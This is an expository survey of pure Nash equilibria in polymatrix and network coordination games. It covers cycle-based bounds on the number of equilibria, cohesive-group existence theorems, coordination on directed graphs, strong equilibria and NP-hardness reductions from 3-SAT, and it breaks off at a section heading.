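A game with positive cycles can have many equilibria, but the positive cycles limit how many. A set of players that meets every positive cycle is called a positive feedback vertex set. Let t be the size of the smallest such set. Aracena (2008) proved in *Maximum number of fixed points in regulatory Boolean networks* that there are at most 2^t fixed points. For networks of threshold functions, *Positive and negative circuits in discrete neural networks* had already derived an upper bound from the structure and number of the positive cycles.

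The bound follows from Thomas's first rule. Let P be a set of t players that meets every positive cycle, and fix the actions of everyone in P. The others play a smaller polymatrix game, in which player i's bias is h_i plus the sum of W_ij x_j over the players j in P. This game is still tie-free and has no positive cycles, so it has at most one equilibrium. In any equilibrium of the full game with these actions for P, the other players' actions form an equilibrium of the smaller game. Each of the 2^t ways to fix the actions of P therefore gives at most one equilibrium of the full game, so there are at most 2^t in total. Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas turn this argument into an algorithm for listing all the fixed points.

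A weaker bound ignores the signs and uses the size of the smallest set of players that includes at least one from every cycle. *Fixed points in conjunctive networks and maximal independent sets in graph contractions* (Aracena, Richard and Salinas, 2015) notes that researchers in information theory found this bound independently while studying network coding. The difference between the bounds can be large. For ten separate pairs playing matching pennies, the unsigned bound is 2^10 and the signed bound is 1.

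If all links are mutual and the two weights on each link have the same sign, every linked pair forms a positive cycle. Then t is the smallest number of players who together touch every link. For example, if one central player is linked to all the others and there are no other links, t is 1 and the game has at most two equilibria, however many players there are.

The table applies the results to some small tie-free games. In the last two, every pair of players has a mutual link with weight 1 or −1 in both directions, and there are no biases.

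| Game | Positive cycles | Negative cycles | 2^t | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination pair | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One-way ring of three who want to differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-way ring of four who want to differ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle who want to differ, with biases of 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Four players who want to match | 20 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
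| Four players who want to differ | 12 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Some games reach the bound. In a game made of k separate coordination pairs, t = k and each pair can play either of its two equilibria, so the game has 2^k equilibria.

Computing t is NP-hard in general. If all links are positive, t is the smallest number of players whose removal destroys every cycle, and deciding whether k players are enough is a classic NP-complete problem. But any set of players that meets every positive cycle gives a valid bound, even if it is not the smallest.

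### When positive and negative cycles meet

The two four-player games in the table have the same t but different numbers of equilibria. For networks in which all links are positive, *Number of fixed points and disjoint cycles in monotone Boolean networks* (Aracena, Richard and Salinas, 2016) gives a sharper bound that depends on both t and ν, the largest number of cycles that can be chosen so that no two share a player. The number of fixed points is at most 2 plus the sum of the ν − 1 largest binomial coefficients C(t, k). With four players all linked to one another, t is 3 and ν is 2, so the bound is 2 + 3 = 5. The game in which everyone wants to differ has six equilibria, so negative cycles can allow more equilibria than are possible in any four-player game with only positive links.

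Negative cycles can also remove equilibria. When h_3 is 0.9, the three-player example has two strict equilibria, (+, −, +) and (−, +, −), and its only effective cycle is the positive one between players 1 and 3. If we lower player 1's weight on player 3 from 2 to 1, give player 1 a bias of 1, and set h_3 to 0, player 1 plays + unless both others play −. Player 2 still does the opposite of player 1, and player 3 still copies player 1. The profile (+, −, +) remains an equilibrium, but at (−, +, −) player 1 would now switch to + because player 2 plays +. The link from player 2 to player 1 has become effective, and the negative cycle it completes has removed the second equilibrium.

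Richard proved that a strongly connected network has at most one fixed point if it has exactly one positive cycle and at least one negative cycle, and that it has at least one fixed point if it has exactly one negative cycle and at least one positive cycle. The modified game has one cycle of each kind, so it has exactly one equilibrium, although the bound 2^t is 2. Taking k separate copies of this game still gives only one equilibrium, but raises the bound to 2^k.

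For most networks with both positive and negative cycles, the signs alone do not determine the number of equilibria. *Period Piece* describes recent research on how hard it is to decide, given a signed graph, whether some Boolean network with that graph has, for example, at least k fixed points.

### Why ties break the bound

Suppose n players have no links and no biases. Everyone is always indifferent, so all 2^n profiles are pure equilibria. But there are no cycles, so t is 0 and the bound would allow only one equilibrium.

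Ties can have this effect in connected games too. In an example from Vanelli and colleagues, player 1 wants to match player 2, who has a bias α and ignores player 1. If α is positive, both play +, and if it is negative, both play −. If α is 0, both profiles are equilibria, although the game has no cycle. Without biases, the triangle of players who want to differ has six equilibria, more than the bound of four that t = 2 would give.

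When players may be indifferent, the equilibrium conditions become "≥ 0", so their sum can be zero and there may be no link with the required sign. The proof of the first rule then fails, but it still works if one of the two inequalities is strict. In a game without positive cycles, a strict equilibrium is therefore the only pure equilibrium, even if ties occur at other profiles. By the same argument as before, any two-action polymatrix game has at most 2^t strict equilibria.

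Counting ties as cycles extends the bound to all pure equilibria. *Neural networks and games* assumes that an indifferent player keeps their current action. Under this rule, a player who can be indifferent behaves as if they had a link to themselves with a tiny positive weight. The fixed points of the resulting Boolean network are exactly the pure equilibria, including those with ties, and Aracena's bound applies if each self-link counts as a positive cycle of length one. For n isolated, indifferent players, t is then n, and the bound of 2^n is exact. In the triangle without biases, all three players can be indifferent, so t is 3 and the bound is eight.

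## When can a closely linked group secure an equilibrium for the whole network?

In most games with both positive and negative cycles, the signs of the weights alone do not determine whether a pure equilibrium exists, but their sizes sometimes can. If the members of a group give more weight to one another than to everyone else, they may have a joint choice of actions that none of them wants to change, whatever the other players do. These actions act as fixed biases on the other players, so the whole game has a pure equilibrium if the other players have one under those biases.

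### Cohesive groups in coordination games

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) studied networks in which every player wants to match their neighbours, and all links are mutual and count equally. Suppose a player gets 1 − q for each neighbour they match on +, q for each neighbour they match on −, and nothing for a mismatch. Then + is a best response exactly when at least a fraction q of the player's neighbours play +, and − is a best response exactly when at least a fraction 1 − q play −.

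Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a fraction p of their neighbours inside the group. Let X be the set of players who choose +. Morris (1997) notes in the working-paper version of *Contagion* that the profile is an equilibrium if and only if X is q-cohesive and the set of all other players is (1 − q)-cohesive. Morris assumes an infinite population, but the result follows directly from the best responses, so it also holds for a finite one.

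Six players form two triangles, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and one more link joins players 3 and 4. Players 3 and 4 each have two of their three neighbours in their own triangle, and the others have all their neighbours there, so both triangles are 2/3-cohesive. One triangle can therefore play + and the other − whenever q is between 1/3 and 2/3. With q = 1/2 the game has four equilibria: everyone on +, everyone on −, and the two profiles in which the triangles differ. If q is 0.7 and only the first triangle plays +, player 3 has too few neighbours on + and switches to −, and players 1 and 2 then do the same.

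If a straight line between two rows divides an infinite square grid, every player has at least three of their four neighbours on their own side. One side can therefore play + and the other − whenever q is between 1/4 and 3/4. Morris mainly asked when an action can spread from a finite group to the whole population, and cohesive groups are the obstacle. In one example, each player is linked to the three other members of their family and to one outsider. If q is above 1/4, a family that plays − never switches, because at most a quarter of any member's neighbours play +.

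### Mixing players who want to match and players who want to differ

A matcher is a player influenced only by positive links, and a differer is one influenced only by negative links. On a network with mutual links of equal weight, a game with only matchers or only differers has an exact potential. But a linked matcher and differer play matching pennies with each other, so a game with such a pair has no exact potential and may have no pure equilibrium.

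For example, suppose two matchers and two differers are all linked to one another and have no biases. Each player has three neighbours, so nobody is ever indifferent.

- If the matchers choose different actions, the one on + needs both differers on +, and the one on − needs both on −.
- If both matchers play +, each needs at least one differer on + as well. But that differer has at least two neighbours on + and would switch to −.
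- If both play −, the same argument applies with the signs swapped.

So there is no equilibrium. The matchers need a differer to join them, and no differer will.

If one of the differers becomes a matcher, the network has an equilibrium in which the three matchers play + and the differer plays −. Each matcher has two neighbours on +, so + is its best response whatever the differer plays.

### The theorem for signed networks

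Vanelli and colleagues generalise this idea to any two-action polymatrix game. They divide the players into a group R and the remaining players S. For a player i, let w_i^R be the sum of |W_ij| over the players j in R, and let w_i^S be the same sum over S. Suppose all links within R are positive, and that for some action a, either +1 or −1,

w_i^R + a h_i ≥ w_i^S for every player i in R.

Suppose also that the players in S have a pure equilibrium among themselves when everyone in R plays a. Then the whole game has a pure equilibrium in which everyone in R plays a.

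To prove this, let everyone in R play a. For a player i in R, the equilibrium condition from the first section becomes

w_i^R + a h_i + a Σ W_ij x_j ≥ 0, summed over the players j in S.

The last term is at least −w_i^S, so the inequality above guarantees the condition whatever the players in S do. The only remaining step is to choose an equilibrium for S.

Without biases, the inequality requires each member of R to have at least half of their total weight inside R. This is Morris's condition for p = 1/2, with absolute weights instead of numbers of neighbours. The links between R and S can have any sign and run one way. The theorem limits how strongly S influences R, but not how strongly R influences S.

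The theorem applies to the three-player example from the first section. Let R be players 1 and 3, who have positive links to each other, and let S be player 2. Player 1 has weight 2 inside R and 1 outside. Player 3 has weight 1 inside R, none outside, and a bias h_3 of 1. The inequality holds for a = +1, and also for a = −1, where player 3 satisfies it with equality. Player 2 alone always has a best response. The theorem therefore gives two equilibria, (+, −, +) and (−, +, −), which are the game's only two. If h_3 rises to 1.1, the inequality fails for a = −1 and the second equilibrium disappears.

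If R is structurally balanced, relabelling the actions of one of its two opposing camps makes all links within R positive. The same result then holds with τ_i h_i in place of a h_i, where τ_i is +1 for players in one camp and −1 for players in the other. In the resulting equilibrium R is polarised, with each camp playing its own action. In an example from Vanelli and colleagues, the group has four players in camps {1, 4} and {2, 3}, each with a weight of 3 or 4 inside the group and 1 outside. Two other players are not linked to each other. The game has an equilibrium in which the camps oppose each other, even though the network as a whole is not balanced.

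The condition on S matters too, because if S contains a pair playing matching pennies that nobody else influences, the game has no pure equilibrium, however cohesive R is. Vanelli and colleagues give two cases in which S always has an equilibrium: when S is structurally balanced, and when the weights within S are symmetric, which gives S an exact potential. Both guarantee an equilibrium for any biases, so they still apply after R's actions change the biases in S. For the same reason, having no negative directed cycle in S is also enough.

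The theorem grew out of results on networks with mutual links. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2020) showed in *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* that if the matchers in a mixed network form a cohesive group, the game has at least two equilibria, one with all matchers on + and one with all matchers on −. They treat the differers as a disturbance to the matchers' game and ask how large a disturbance an equilibrium can withstand.

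This approach also works with more than two actions. Suppose we average the payoffs of the players in R over all the profiles S could play, and the averaged game has an equilibrium. If each player in R would lose, by switching to any other action in that game, at least twice the largest amount by which their actual payoff can differ from the average, then R's equilibrium actions remain best responses whatever S does.

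### Reaching an equilibrium and staying there

Even when an equilibrium exists, players may never reach it by switching to best responses one at a time. Vanelli and colleagues give an example with eight players, seven of whom have only positive links to one another. The game has exactly two equilibria, and the seven agree in both. But players 1, 2 and 3 pay attention only to one another, and so do players 5, 6 and 7. If these two groups start on opposite actions, neither group ever changes, and players 4 and 8 then have no equilibrium between them.

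To rule this out, Vanelli and colleagues require R to be indecomposable. Let all links within R be positive, and divide R into two non-empty parts, with one part playing + and the other −. R is indecomposable if, for every such division, at least one player wants to change sides even if everyone in S supports that player's current action. For a player i in part P, which plays a, this means

w_i^P + a h_i + w_i^S < w_i^Q,

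where Q is the other part. It follows that no equilibrium splits R. Moreover, from every profile, a sequence of best responses within R leads to agreement after at most as many switches as R has members, and the same sequence works whatever S is playing.

Cohesiveness alone does not imply this. In another example from Vanelli and colleagues, four players have weights of 4, 3, 3 and 3 inside their group and 1 outside, but the game has a strict equilibrium in which two of them play + and two play −.

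Now suppose R is indecomposable and also satisfies a stricter form of cohesiveness, w_i^R − |h_i| > w_i^S for every member. What happens next depends on S:

- If S is structurally balanced, then from every profile some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium in which R agrees.
- If the weights within S are symmetric, there is also a set of such equilibria that no best response can leave. If randomly chosen players keep switching to best responses, they enter this set with probability 1 and remain in it.

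In the first case, players may not stay in equilibrium, because an indifferent player in S may switch. For balanced R, the same results hold with the two polarised profiles in place of agreement.

The three matchers with one differer meet both conditions. Each matcher has weight 2 inside the group and 1 outside. If the matchers split, the lone matcher has support of at most 1, from the differer, against 2 from the other matchers, so it changes sides.

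Suppose two matchers and one differer are all linked to one another, and the matchers disagree. If the differer plays +, the matcher on + is indifferent and the matcher on − has no support from S. But if both matchers had full support from S, neither would have to change sides, so R is not indecomposable. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) point out in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* that best responses can still lead from every profile to an equilibrium of this game, so indecomposability is sufficient but not necessary. By contrast, in a network with only positive links, when R contains all the players, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for the two profiles of agreement to be reachable from every profile and impossible to leave.

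### An exact condition when everyone is linked

When all pairs of players are linked with equal weight, a player's best response depends only on how many others play +. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2020) uses this to determine exactly when a mix of matchers and differers has a pure equilibrium. Each player i has a threshold t_i. A matcher prefers + when more than t_i others play it, and a differer prefers + when fewer than t_i do.

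Suppose k players in total play +. A player on + then has k − 1 others on +, while a player on − has k. So matchers with thresholds of at most k − 1 must play +, and those with thresholds of at least k must play −. A matcher with a threshold strictly between k − 1 and k would want to switch from either action. Differers with thresholds below k − 1 must play −, those with thresholds above k must play +, and the rest can do either. An equilibrium with k players on + therefore exists exactly when

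- no matcher's threshold lies strictly between k − 1 and k, and
- the number of differers needed on +, which is k minus the number of matchers on +, is at least the number with thresholds above k and at most the number with thresholds of at least k − 1.

With n players, one need only check the n + 1 possible values of k instead of all 2^n profiles.

If nobody has a bias, every threshold is (n − 1)/2. Suppose there is at least one matcher and at least one differer. When n is even, an equilibrium exists exactly when there are at least n/2 + 1 matchers. This is also exactly when the matchers are cohesive, so cohesion is necessary as well as sufficient. When n is odd, an equilibrium always exists, even if the matchers are not cohesive. But if there are at most (n + 1)/2 matchers, the equilibria depend on ties, and giving two matchers small biases in opposite directions removes all the equilibria.

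In an infinite population with continuously distributed thresholds, an equilibrium always exists, because the fraction of players who want to play + is a continuous function of the fraction who play it, and any continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point.

### How much the conditions miss

Cohesiveness is a demanding condition because every member of R must be able to withstand the worst that S could do, even if S never does it. A single weakly attached member violates it. Suppose matchers 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, player 4 is a differer linked to players 1, 2 and 5, and player 5 is a matcher linked only to player 4. The four matchers are not a cohesive group, because player 5 has no links to the other three. But the game has a strict equilibrium in which the triangle plays + and players 4 and 5 play −.

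The later theorem covers this game because R can be just the triangle, whereas the 2021 theorem of Arditti and colleagues takes R to be all the matchers. When the triangle's players choose +, player 4 always prefers −, and player 5 copies player 4. Removing both of player 4's links to the triangle leaves players 4 and 5 playing matching pennies, so the game then has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

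In other games, no non-empty R works. One example is a game with four differers who are all linked to one another and have no biases. If R is a single player, all of that player's weight is outside R. If R is a pair, each member has weight 1 inside R and 2 outside. Groups of three or four are not balanced. The game still has equilibria because it has a potential, and the table in the previous section showed that there are six.

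Finding a suitable R can also be difficult. If all links within some set of players are positive, one can find its largest cohesive subset for a given action by repeatedly removing any player who violates the inequality. Removing a player only makes the inequality harder for the others to satisfy, so this process never removes a member of a cohesive subset. But the players outside R must still have an equilibrium, and testing indecomposability directly means checking every way to split R in two. Vanelli and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for checking their conditions, and necessary conditions for an equilibrium, to future work.

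## Does coordination along one-way links still produce a pure equilibrium when players have more than two actions?

With two actions, positive links alone guarantee a pure equilibrium, even when they run only one way. A positive link makes a player favour whatever the neighbour plays, and this definition extends easily to three or more actions. But with more than two actions, whether a pure equilibrium always exists depends on the shape of the graph.

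Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs*, studied a simple class of such games. They call the actions colours. Each player has a private set of colours to choose from, and different players' sets may overlap only partly. A player i who picks colour c receives

u_i = β_i(c) + Σ w_ij, summed over the players j who have a link to i and also pick c.

Here w_ij > 0 is the weight of the link from j to i, and β_i(c) is the bonus i gets for choosing c, whatever the others do. The bonuses are non-negative whole numbers. Unless stated otherwise, every weight is 1.

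*Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Simon and Wojtczak, 2017) gives the example of phone operators that offer free calls within their own networks. Each customer wants the same operator as the people they call, but those people may never call back, so the links can be one-way.

If some colour is available to all players and there are no bonuses, everyone choosing that colour is an equilibrium, because each player then collects the full weight of their incoming links. An equilibrium can therefore fail to exist only if there are bonuses or no colour is available to everyone.

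If every link is mutual, with the same weight in both directions, the total weight of the links whose two players match, plus the players' bonuses, is an exact potential for the game. Such a coordination game therefore always has a pure equilibrium, however many colours there are and whichever ones each player can use. *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games* (Ishizuka and Kamiyama, 2022) uses a potential of this form for games in which players are penalised for departing from their preferred action and for differing from their neighbours.

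### A one-way triangle without an equilibrium

Apt, Simon and Wojtczak's example of a game without a pure equilibrium has nine players, but three of them have only one colour available and another three copy another player. Replacing these six with weights and bonuses leaves a triangle in which player 1 influences player 2, player 2 influences player 3, and player 3 influences player 1. Every link has weight 2.

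- Player 1 can choose a or b and gets a bonus of 1 for a.
- Player 2 can choose a or c and gets a bonus of 1 for c.
- Player 3 can choose b or c and gets a bonus of 1 for b.

The table shows that at least one player can gain by switching from each of the eight profiles.

| Profile (1, 2, 3) | Payoffs | A switch that gains |
|---|---|---|
| (a, a, b) | 1, 2, 1 | player 1 to b, for 2 |
| (a, a, c) | 1, 2, 0 | player 3 to b, for 1 |
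| (a, c, b) | 1, 1, 1 | player 3 to c, for 2 |
| (a, c, c) | 1, 1, 2 | player 2 to a, for 2 |
| (b, a, b) | 2, 0, 1 | player 2 to c, for 1 |
| (b, a, c) | 0, 0, 0 | player 1 to a, for 1 |
| (b, c, b) | 2, 1, 1 | player 3 to c, for 2 |
| (b, c, c) | 0, 1, 2 | player 1 to a, for 1 |

Each player has a safe colour, which always pays 1, and a risky colour, which pays 2 if the previous player has chosen it and 0 otherwise. Each player's risky colour is the previous player's safe colour, so a player prefers the risky colour exactly when the previous player chooses the safe one. The game is therefore equivalent to the one-way ring of three players who each want to differ from the next, which also has no pure equilibrium. Although every link rewards matching, the three links form a negative cycle.

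Each player in this example has at most two colours, but there are three colours in total, so the players cannot all label their two actions in a way that makes every link positive.

### When some improvement paths never end

In an improvement path, players switch actions one at a time, each gaining by the switch, for as long as anyone can gain. If the path ends, it ends at a pure equilibrium. In a game with an exact potential, every improvement path ends, but with one-way links a path can go on forever even when equilibria are easy to find.

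Suppose at least three players form a one-way ring, where each can choose a or b and gains by matching the player before them. Player 1 starts on a and everyone else on b. Player 2 switches to a to match player 1, and player 1 then switches to b to match the last player. Now only player 2 is on a, and the same two steps can pass a on to player 3. Action a can travel round the ring forever in this way. But if player 1 had switched to b at the start, everyone would have been on b and the path would have ended after one step.

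A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one improvement path ends. This is weaker than requiring every path to end, but it still implies that a pure equilibrium exists. It also implies that players who make improving switches at random eventually reach an equilibrium with probability 1, provided every improving switch has a positive chance of coming next whenever it is available. A game can have a pure equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives an example whose only pure equilibrium cannot be reached by any improvement path from some profiles.

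If the graph has no directed cycles, every improvement path ends. To prove this, Apt and colleagues order the players so that each comes after everyone who influences them, and list the payoffs in that order. They compare lists lexicographically, so the first entry that differs decides which list is higher. When a player gains by switching, the payoffs of earlier players stay the same and the player's own payoff rises, so the list moves up even if later payoffs fall. The path therefore never repeats a profile, and since there are finitely many profiles, it must end.

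This argument works for any payoffs, weights and bonuses. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) proves that acyclic networks also guarantee a pure equilibrium in games where players can share a public good only to a limited extent.

### Three passes round a ring

Apt and colleagues show that, on a one-way ring with weights of 1, a suitable order of switches reaches an equilibrium from any profile, whatever the bonuses. Because bonuses are whole numbers and copying the previous player adds only 1 to a player's payoff, at least one of the colours with the player's highest bonus is always a best response. If the previous player's colour is one of these, it is a best response, and otherwise any of them is. In the procedure, players who switch always choose a best response of this kind.

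1. Go round the ring from player 1 to player n − 1, letting each player switch if they can gain. A switch affects only the next player, so at the end only player n may still want to switch.
2. Continue from player n round the ring. At each step, only the player whose turn it is can want to switch, so if that player doesn't, the profile is an equilibrium. If all n players switch, everyone now has a colour with their highest bonus.
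3. Go round again from player n. A player can now gain only by copying the previous player. So if player n switches, it is to player n − 1's colour, and only this colour can spread further. It stops at the latest when it reaches player n − 1, who already has it.

This takes at most 3n − 1 switches. Each player looks for a best response at most three times, each time by reading through their list of colours, so the procedure takes linear time. Simon and Wojtczak show that linear time is also enough on a ring if some players' colours are fixed in advance.

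The same method works on any graph whose strongly connected components are all single players or simple one-way rings. As in the section on signs, it solves the components in order and treats the colours already chosen outside a component as bonuses inside it. The procedure for rings allows arbitrary bonuses, so it can handle every component. The nine-player example is not such a graph, because each player in its triangle influences the next both directly and through a copier.

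If there are only two colours in total, every graph has an equilibrium. All links are then positive, so the two-step method from the section on signs finds an equilibrium in at most 2n switches. Some improvement paths may still go on forever, as in the example of the travelling colour, which uses only two colours.

### How much weight and how many bonuses a ring allows

The procedure for rings can fail with larger weights. If a link has weight 2, a player may gain by copying the previous player even when that means giving up a bonus of 1, so the second pass no longer leaves everyone with a highest-bonus colour. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, determined how far one can relax the conditions.

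| One-way ring of n players | Number of switches that is always enough |
|---|---|
| Any weights, at most one player with bonuses | 2n − 1 |
| Any weights, two players with bonuses | 3n |
| Any bonuses, at most one weight other than 1 | 3n − 1 |
| Any bonuses, two weights other than 1 | 4n − 1 |
| Three players with bonuses and three weights other than 1 | there may be no equilibrium |

The triangle above shows that these limits cannot be relaxed further. It has exactly three players with bonuses and three links of weight 2.

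The proof for two players with bonuses tracks where new colours enter the ring. Players without bonuses gain only by copying the previous player, so a new colour can enter only at the two players with bonuses. A player who already has a highest-bonus colour cannot gain by switching to another colour unless the previous player has it. The two players therefore cannot keep introducing new colours in turn.

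Apt and colleagues use this result for open chains of rings, where each ring shares exactly one player with the next, all weights are 1 and there are no bonuses. For a shared player, the link from the other ring acts as a bonus of 1, so each ring has at most two players with bonuses. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the first ring in which someone wants to switch and brings it to an equilibrium. The previous ring may then no longer be in equilibrium, but a measure of overall progress increases every time. For m rings of v players each, at most 3vm³ switches are enough. *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs* (Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) also considers weighted chains, chains that close into a loop, and rings with certain extra links.

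For directed graphs in general, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if all weights are 1 and there are no bonuses.

### When groups can switch together

Even at a pure equilibrium, a group may gain by switching together. Suppose two players influence each other, and one can choose colour a or c while the other can choose b or c. The profile (a, b) gives both players 0 and is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching to c alone. If both switch, each gets 1. In a strong equilibrium, no group of any size can switch together so that every member gains.

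In a coordination game, a group can gain by leaving a pure equilibrium only if its members lie on directed cycles whose players all switch to the same colour. Each member must have an incoming link from another member who switches to the same colour, because otherwise they could have gained by switching alone. Followed backwards, these links eventually form a cycle. An acyclic graph has no cycles, so every pure equilibrium on it is strong.

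In a pure equilibrium on a one-way ring, the only group that can gain by deviating is the whole ring, by switching to a common colour. One such switch is enough to reach a strong equilibrium if the players choose the right colour. Among the colours that would make everyone better off than in the original equilibrium, they choose one that gives some fixed player the highest bonus. If the whole ring could then gain by switching to another colour, that colour would also make everyone better off than in the original equilibrium and would give the fixed player a higher bonus, which contradicts the choice.

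Strong equilibria also always exist if there are only two colours, if every strongly connected component is a single player or a simple ring, or if the graph is an open chain of rings.

For complete graphs, where every two players influence each other, the potential already guarantees a pure equilibrium. If all weights are 1 and there are no bonuses, there is also a strong equilibrium, by a different argument. Players with the same colour then have the same payoff. Whenever a group switches and all its members gain, the list of all players' payoffs, sorted from highest to lowest, increases lexicographically. This is because any player outside the group who loses had the same colour, and so the same payoff, as a player who left for a higher payoff. For example, if four players form two matching pairs and one player joins the other pair, the list changes from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2, 0). The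 list can't increase forever, so every sequence of improving group switches must end, and it can only end at a strong equilibrium.

Mutual links do not guarantee a strong equilibrium on other graphs. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) proves that with mutual links of weight 1 there is always a profile from which no single player or pair can gain by deviating, but that in some games every profile has a group of three that can gain by deviating together. Its example has ten players and four colours. Six players sit at the corners of an octahedron, and each of four of its triangles has its own colour that all three of its players can choose. The other four players each have only one colour available and a link to one corner.

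When the players in one triangle agree on a colour, two of them get 2 or more from staying, but one member would get 3 in the next triangle, where a single-colour player offers extra support. That member and the other two players in the next triangle can all gain by switching to that triangle's colour. Four such moves can return the players to where they started. The game has pure equilibria, because it has a potential, but none of them is strong.

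Even when strong equilibria exist, players may be unable to reach them. In Apt and colleagues' twelve-player example on a weighted graph, all players have the same three colours, and everyone choosing the same colour is a strong equilibrium. But from one starting profile, three players on a one-way triangle keep switching forever, while the other nine never have a reason to move, alone or in a group. Apt and colleagues conjecture that this cannot happen when every player has at most two incoming links, and their simulations support this.

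## How hard is it to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists?

Many games meet none of the conditions in the previous sections. Deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even when every player has two actions and all weights are 0, 1 or −1.

The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed equilibrium quickly. For 30 players with two actions each, this means looking up 1,740 numbers.

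Checking every profile takes time exponential in the size of the polymatrix description, but little time relative to the size of a full payoff table. With two actions per player, it requires only one comparison per table entry.

### A reduction from 3-SAT

A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x_1 or not x_2 or x_3". Each clause has three literals, which are variables or negated variables, and it is true if at least one literal is. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true is NP-complete. We can turn any such formula into a two-action polymatrix game that has a pure equilibrium exactly when such an assignment exists, so a fast test for pure equilibria would also solve 3-SAT.

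The game has these players:

- Each variable has a player who plays + for true and − for false. Variable players have no bias and nobody influences them, so they are always indifferent.
- Each clause has a player C with bias 2. C has weight 1 on each variable that appears without a negation and weight −1 on each negated one.
- Each clause also has two players P and Q who play matching pennies. P wants to match Q, with W_PQ = 1, and Q wants to differ from P, with W_QP = −1. P also gets a bonus of 4 for playing + when C plays +.

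A true literal adds 1 to the clause player's sum and a false one subtracts 1. The sum is therefore −1 if all three literals are false and at least 1 otherwise, so C prefers + exactly when the clause is true.

By the formulas in the first section, the bonus gives P a bias of 1 and a weight of 1 on C, so P's sum is 1 + x_C + x_Q. If C plays +, this sum is positive whatever Q does, so P plays + and Q plays −. If C plays −, the sum is just x_Q, so P and Q play ordinary matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

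In any equilibrium, then, every clause player plays +, so the variable players' actions satisfy the formula. Conversely, if an assignment satisfies the formula, the variable players can play it, and the other players' best responses complete an equilibrium. With v variables and c clauses, the game has v + 3c players and 6c one-way links, so constructing it takes little time. Each satisfying assignment gives exactly one equilibrium, so the game has as many equilibria as the formula has satisfying assignments.

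For the single clause "x_1 or not x_2 or x_3", the game has six players and 64 profiles. The table shows what happens for each choice by the variable players.

| (x_1, x_2, x_3) | C's sum: 2 + x_1 − x_2 + x_3 | C plays | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | 3 | + | P plays +, Q plays − |
| (+, +, −) | 1 | + | P plays +, Q plays − |
| (+, −, +) | 5 | + | P plays +, Q plays − |
| (+, −, −) | 3 | + | P plays +, Q plays − |
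| (−, +, +) | 1 | + | P plays +, Q plays − |
| (−, +, −) | −1 | − | one of them always gains by switching |
| (−, −, +) | 3 | + | P plays +, Q plays − |
| (−, −, −) | 1 | + | P plays +, Q plays − |

The game has seven pure equilibria. If we include all eight possible clauses on the three variables, every assignment makes exactly one clause false. The resulting game has 27 players and no pure equilibrium.

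### The role of ties and cycles

The only cycles in these games are the pairs P and Q, and they are all negative. The section on signs gave a fast method for tie-free games without positive cycles, but that method fails here because the variable players are indifferent.

The problem remains NP-complete for games without ties. To remove the ties, we can replace each variable player with two players who want to match each other, one of whom influences the clause players. Nobody is then ever indifferent, and the game still has an equilibrium exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Every equilibrium of a tie-free game is strict, so deciding whether a game has a strict equilibrium is also NP-complete.

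No strongly connected component of this game has more than two players. One can solve the components in order, but each variable's pair has two equilibria, and whether the later components have an equilibrium depends on all these choices together. Gottlob and colleagues observed something similar for graphical games, where the problem is hard even if the directed graph is acyclic except for some trivial cycles. They therefore looked for easy cases in the undirected graph, where small treewidth helps.

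Simon and Wojtczak list graphical games with two actions per player among the easy cases. This cannot be true in general unless P = NP. No player in the reduction has more than three incoming links, so the game translates into a graphical game of similar size. The claim presumably also requires small treewidth.

### Hardness with mutual links

Irfan and Ortiz proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for linear influence games, which are equivalent to two-action polymatrix games. They note that the earlier proof for graphical games did not seem easy to adapt.

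Their reduction also has variable players and clause players, but it does not need P and Q, because the clause players also influence the variable players. A clause player that plays − pushes each variable in its clause towards the value that makes that variable's literal true. The biases cancel the influence of clause players that play +.

Suppose a clause player plays − in an equilibrium. All its literals must then be false. For any of its variables, every other clause player on − that involves the variable also has a false literal there. All these clause players therefore give the variable player an incentive to switch, which contradicts the equilibrium. So every clause player plays + in an equilibrium, and the assignment satisfies the formula. Conversely, when all clause players play +, the variable players are indifferent and have no reason to deviate.

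Every link in this game is mutual and has opposite weights in its two directions, so each link is a game of matching pennies. The graph is bipartite, with variable players on one side and clause players on the other. If no variable occurs in more than three clauses, no player has more than three neighbours. The satisfiability problem is still NP-complete under this restriction, provided that clauses may have fewer than three literals.

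### Payoffs of 0 and 1

*Social Network Games* had already shown that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for polymatrix games in general. Apt and colleagues showed that it remains NP-complete even when every payoff from a link is 0 or 1, so the hardness does not depend on large or finely tuned payoffs.

The reduction uses the coordination games of the previous section. Each clause gets a one-way triangle that has no equilibrium on its own, and each player in the triangle represents one of the clause's literals. Each of these players has an extra colour, "true" or "false", whichever would make its literal true. If the player for that variable chooses this colour, the triangle player gets a payoff of 4 by copying it, which is better than any other option. One such player is enough to break the cycle, and the others can then play best responses.

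The reduction keeps payoffs at 0 or 1 by replacing a link of weight 4 with four intermediate players who copy the sender. The written proof lets every player choose from all the colours, but then everyone choosing the same colour would always be an equilibrium. The argument works if players keep their private sets of colours. The reduction also shows that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

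### The same game on every link: Nash colouring

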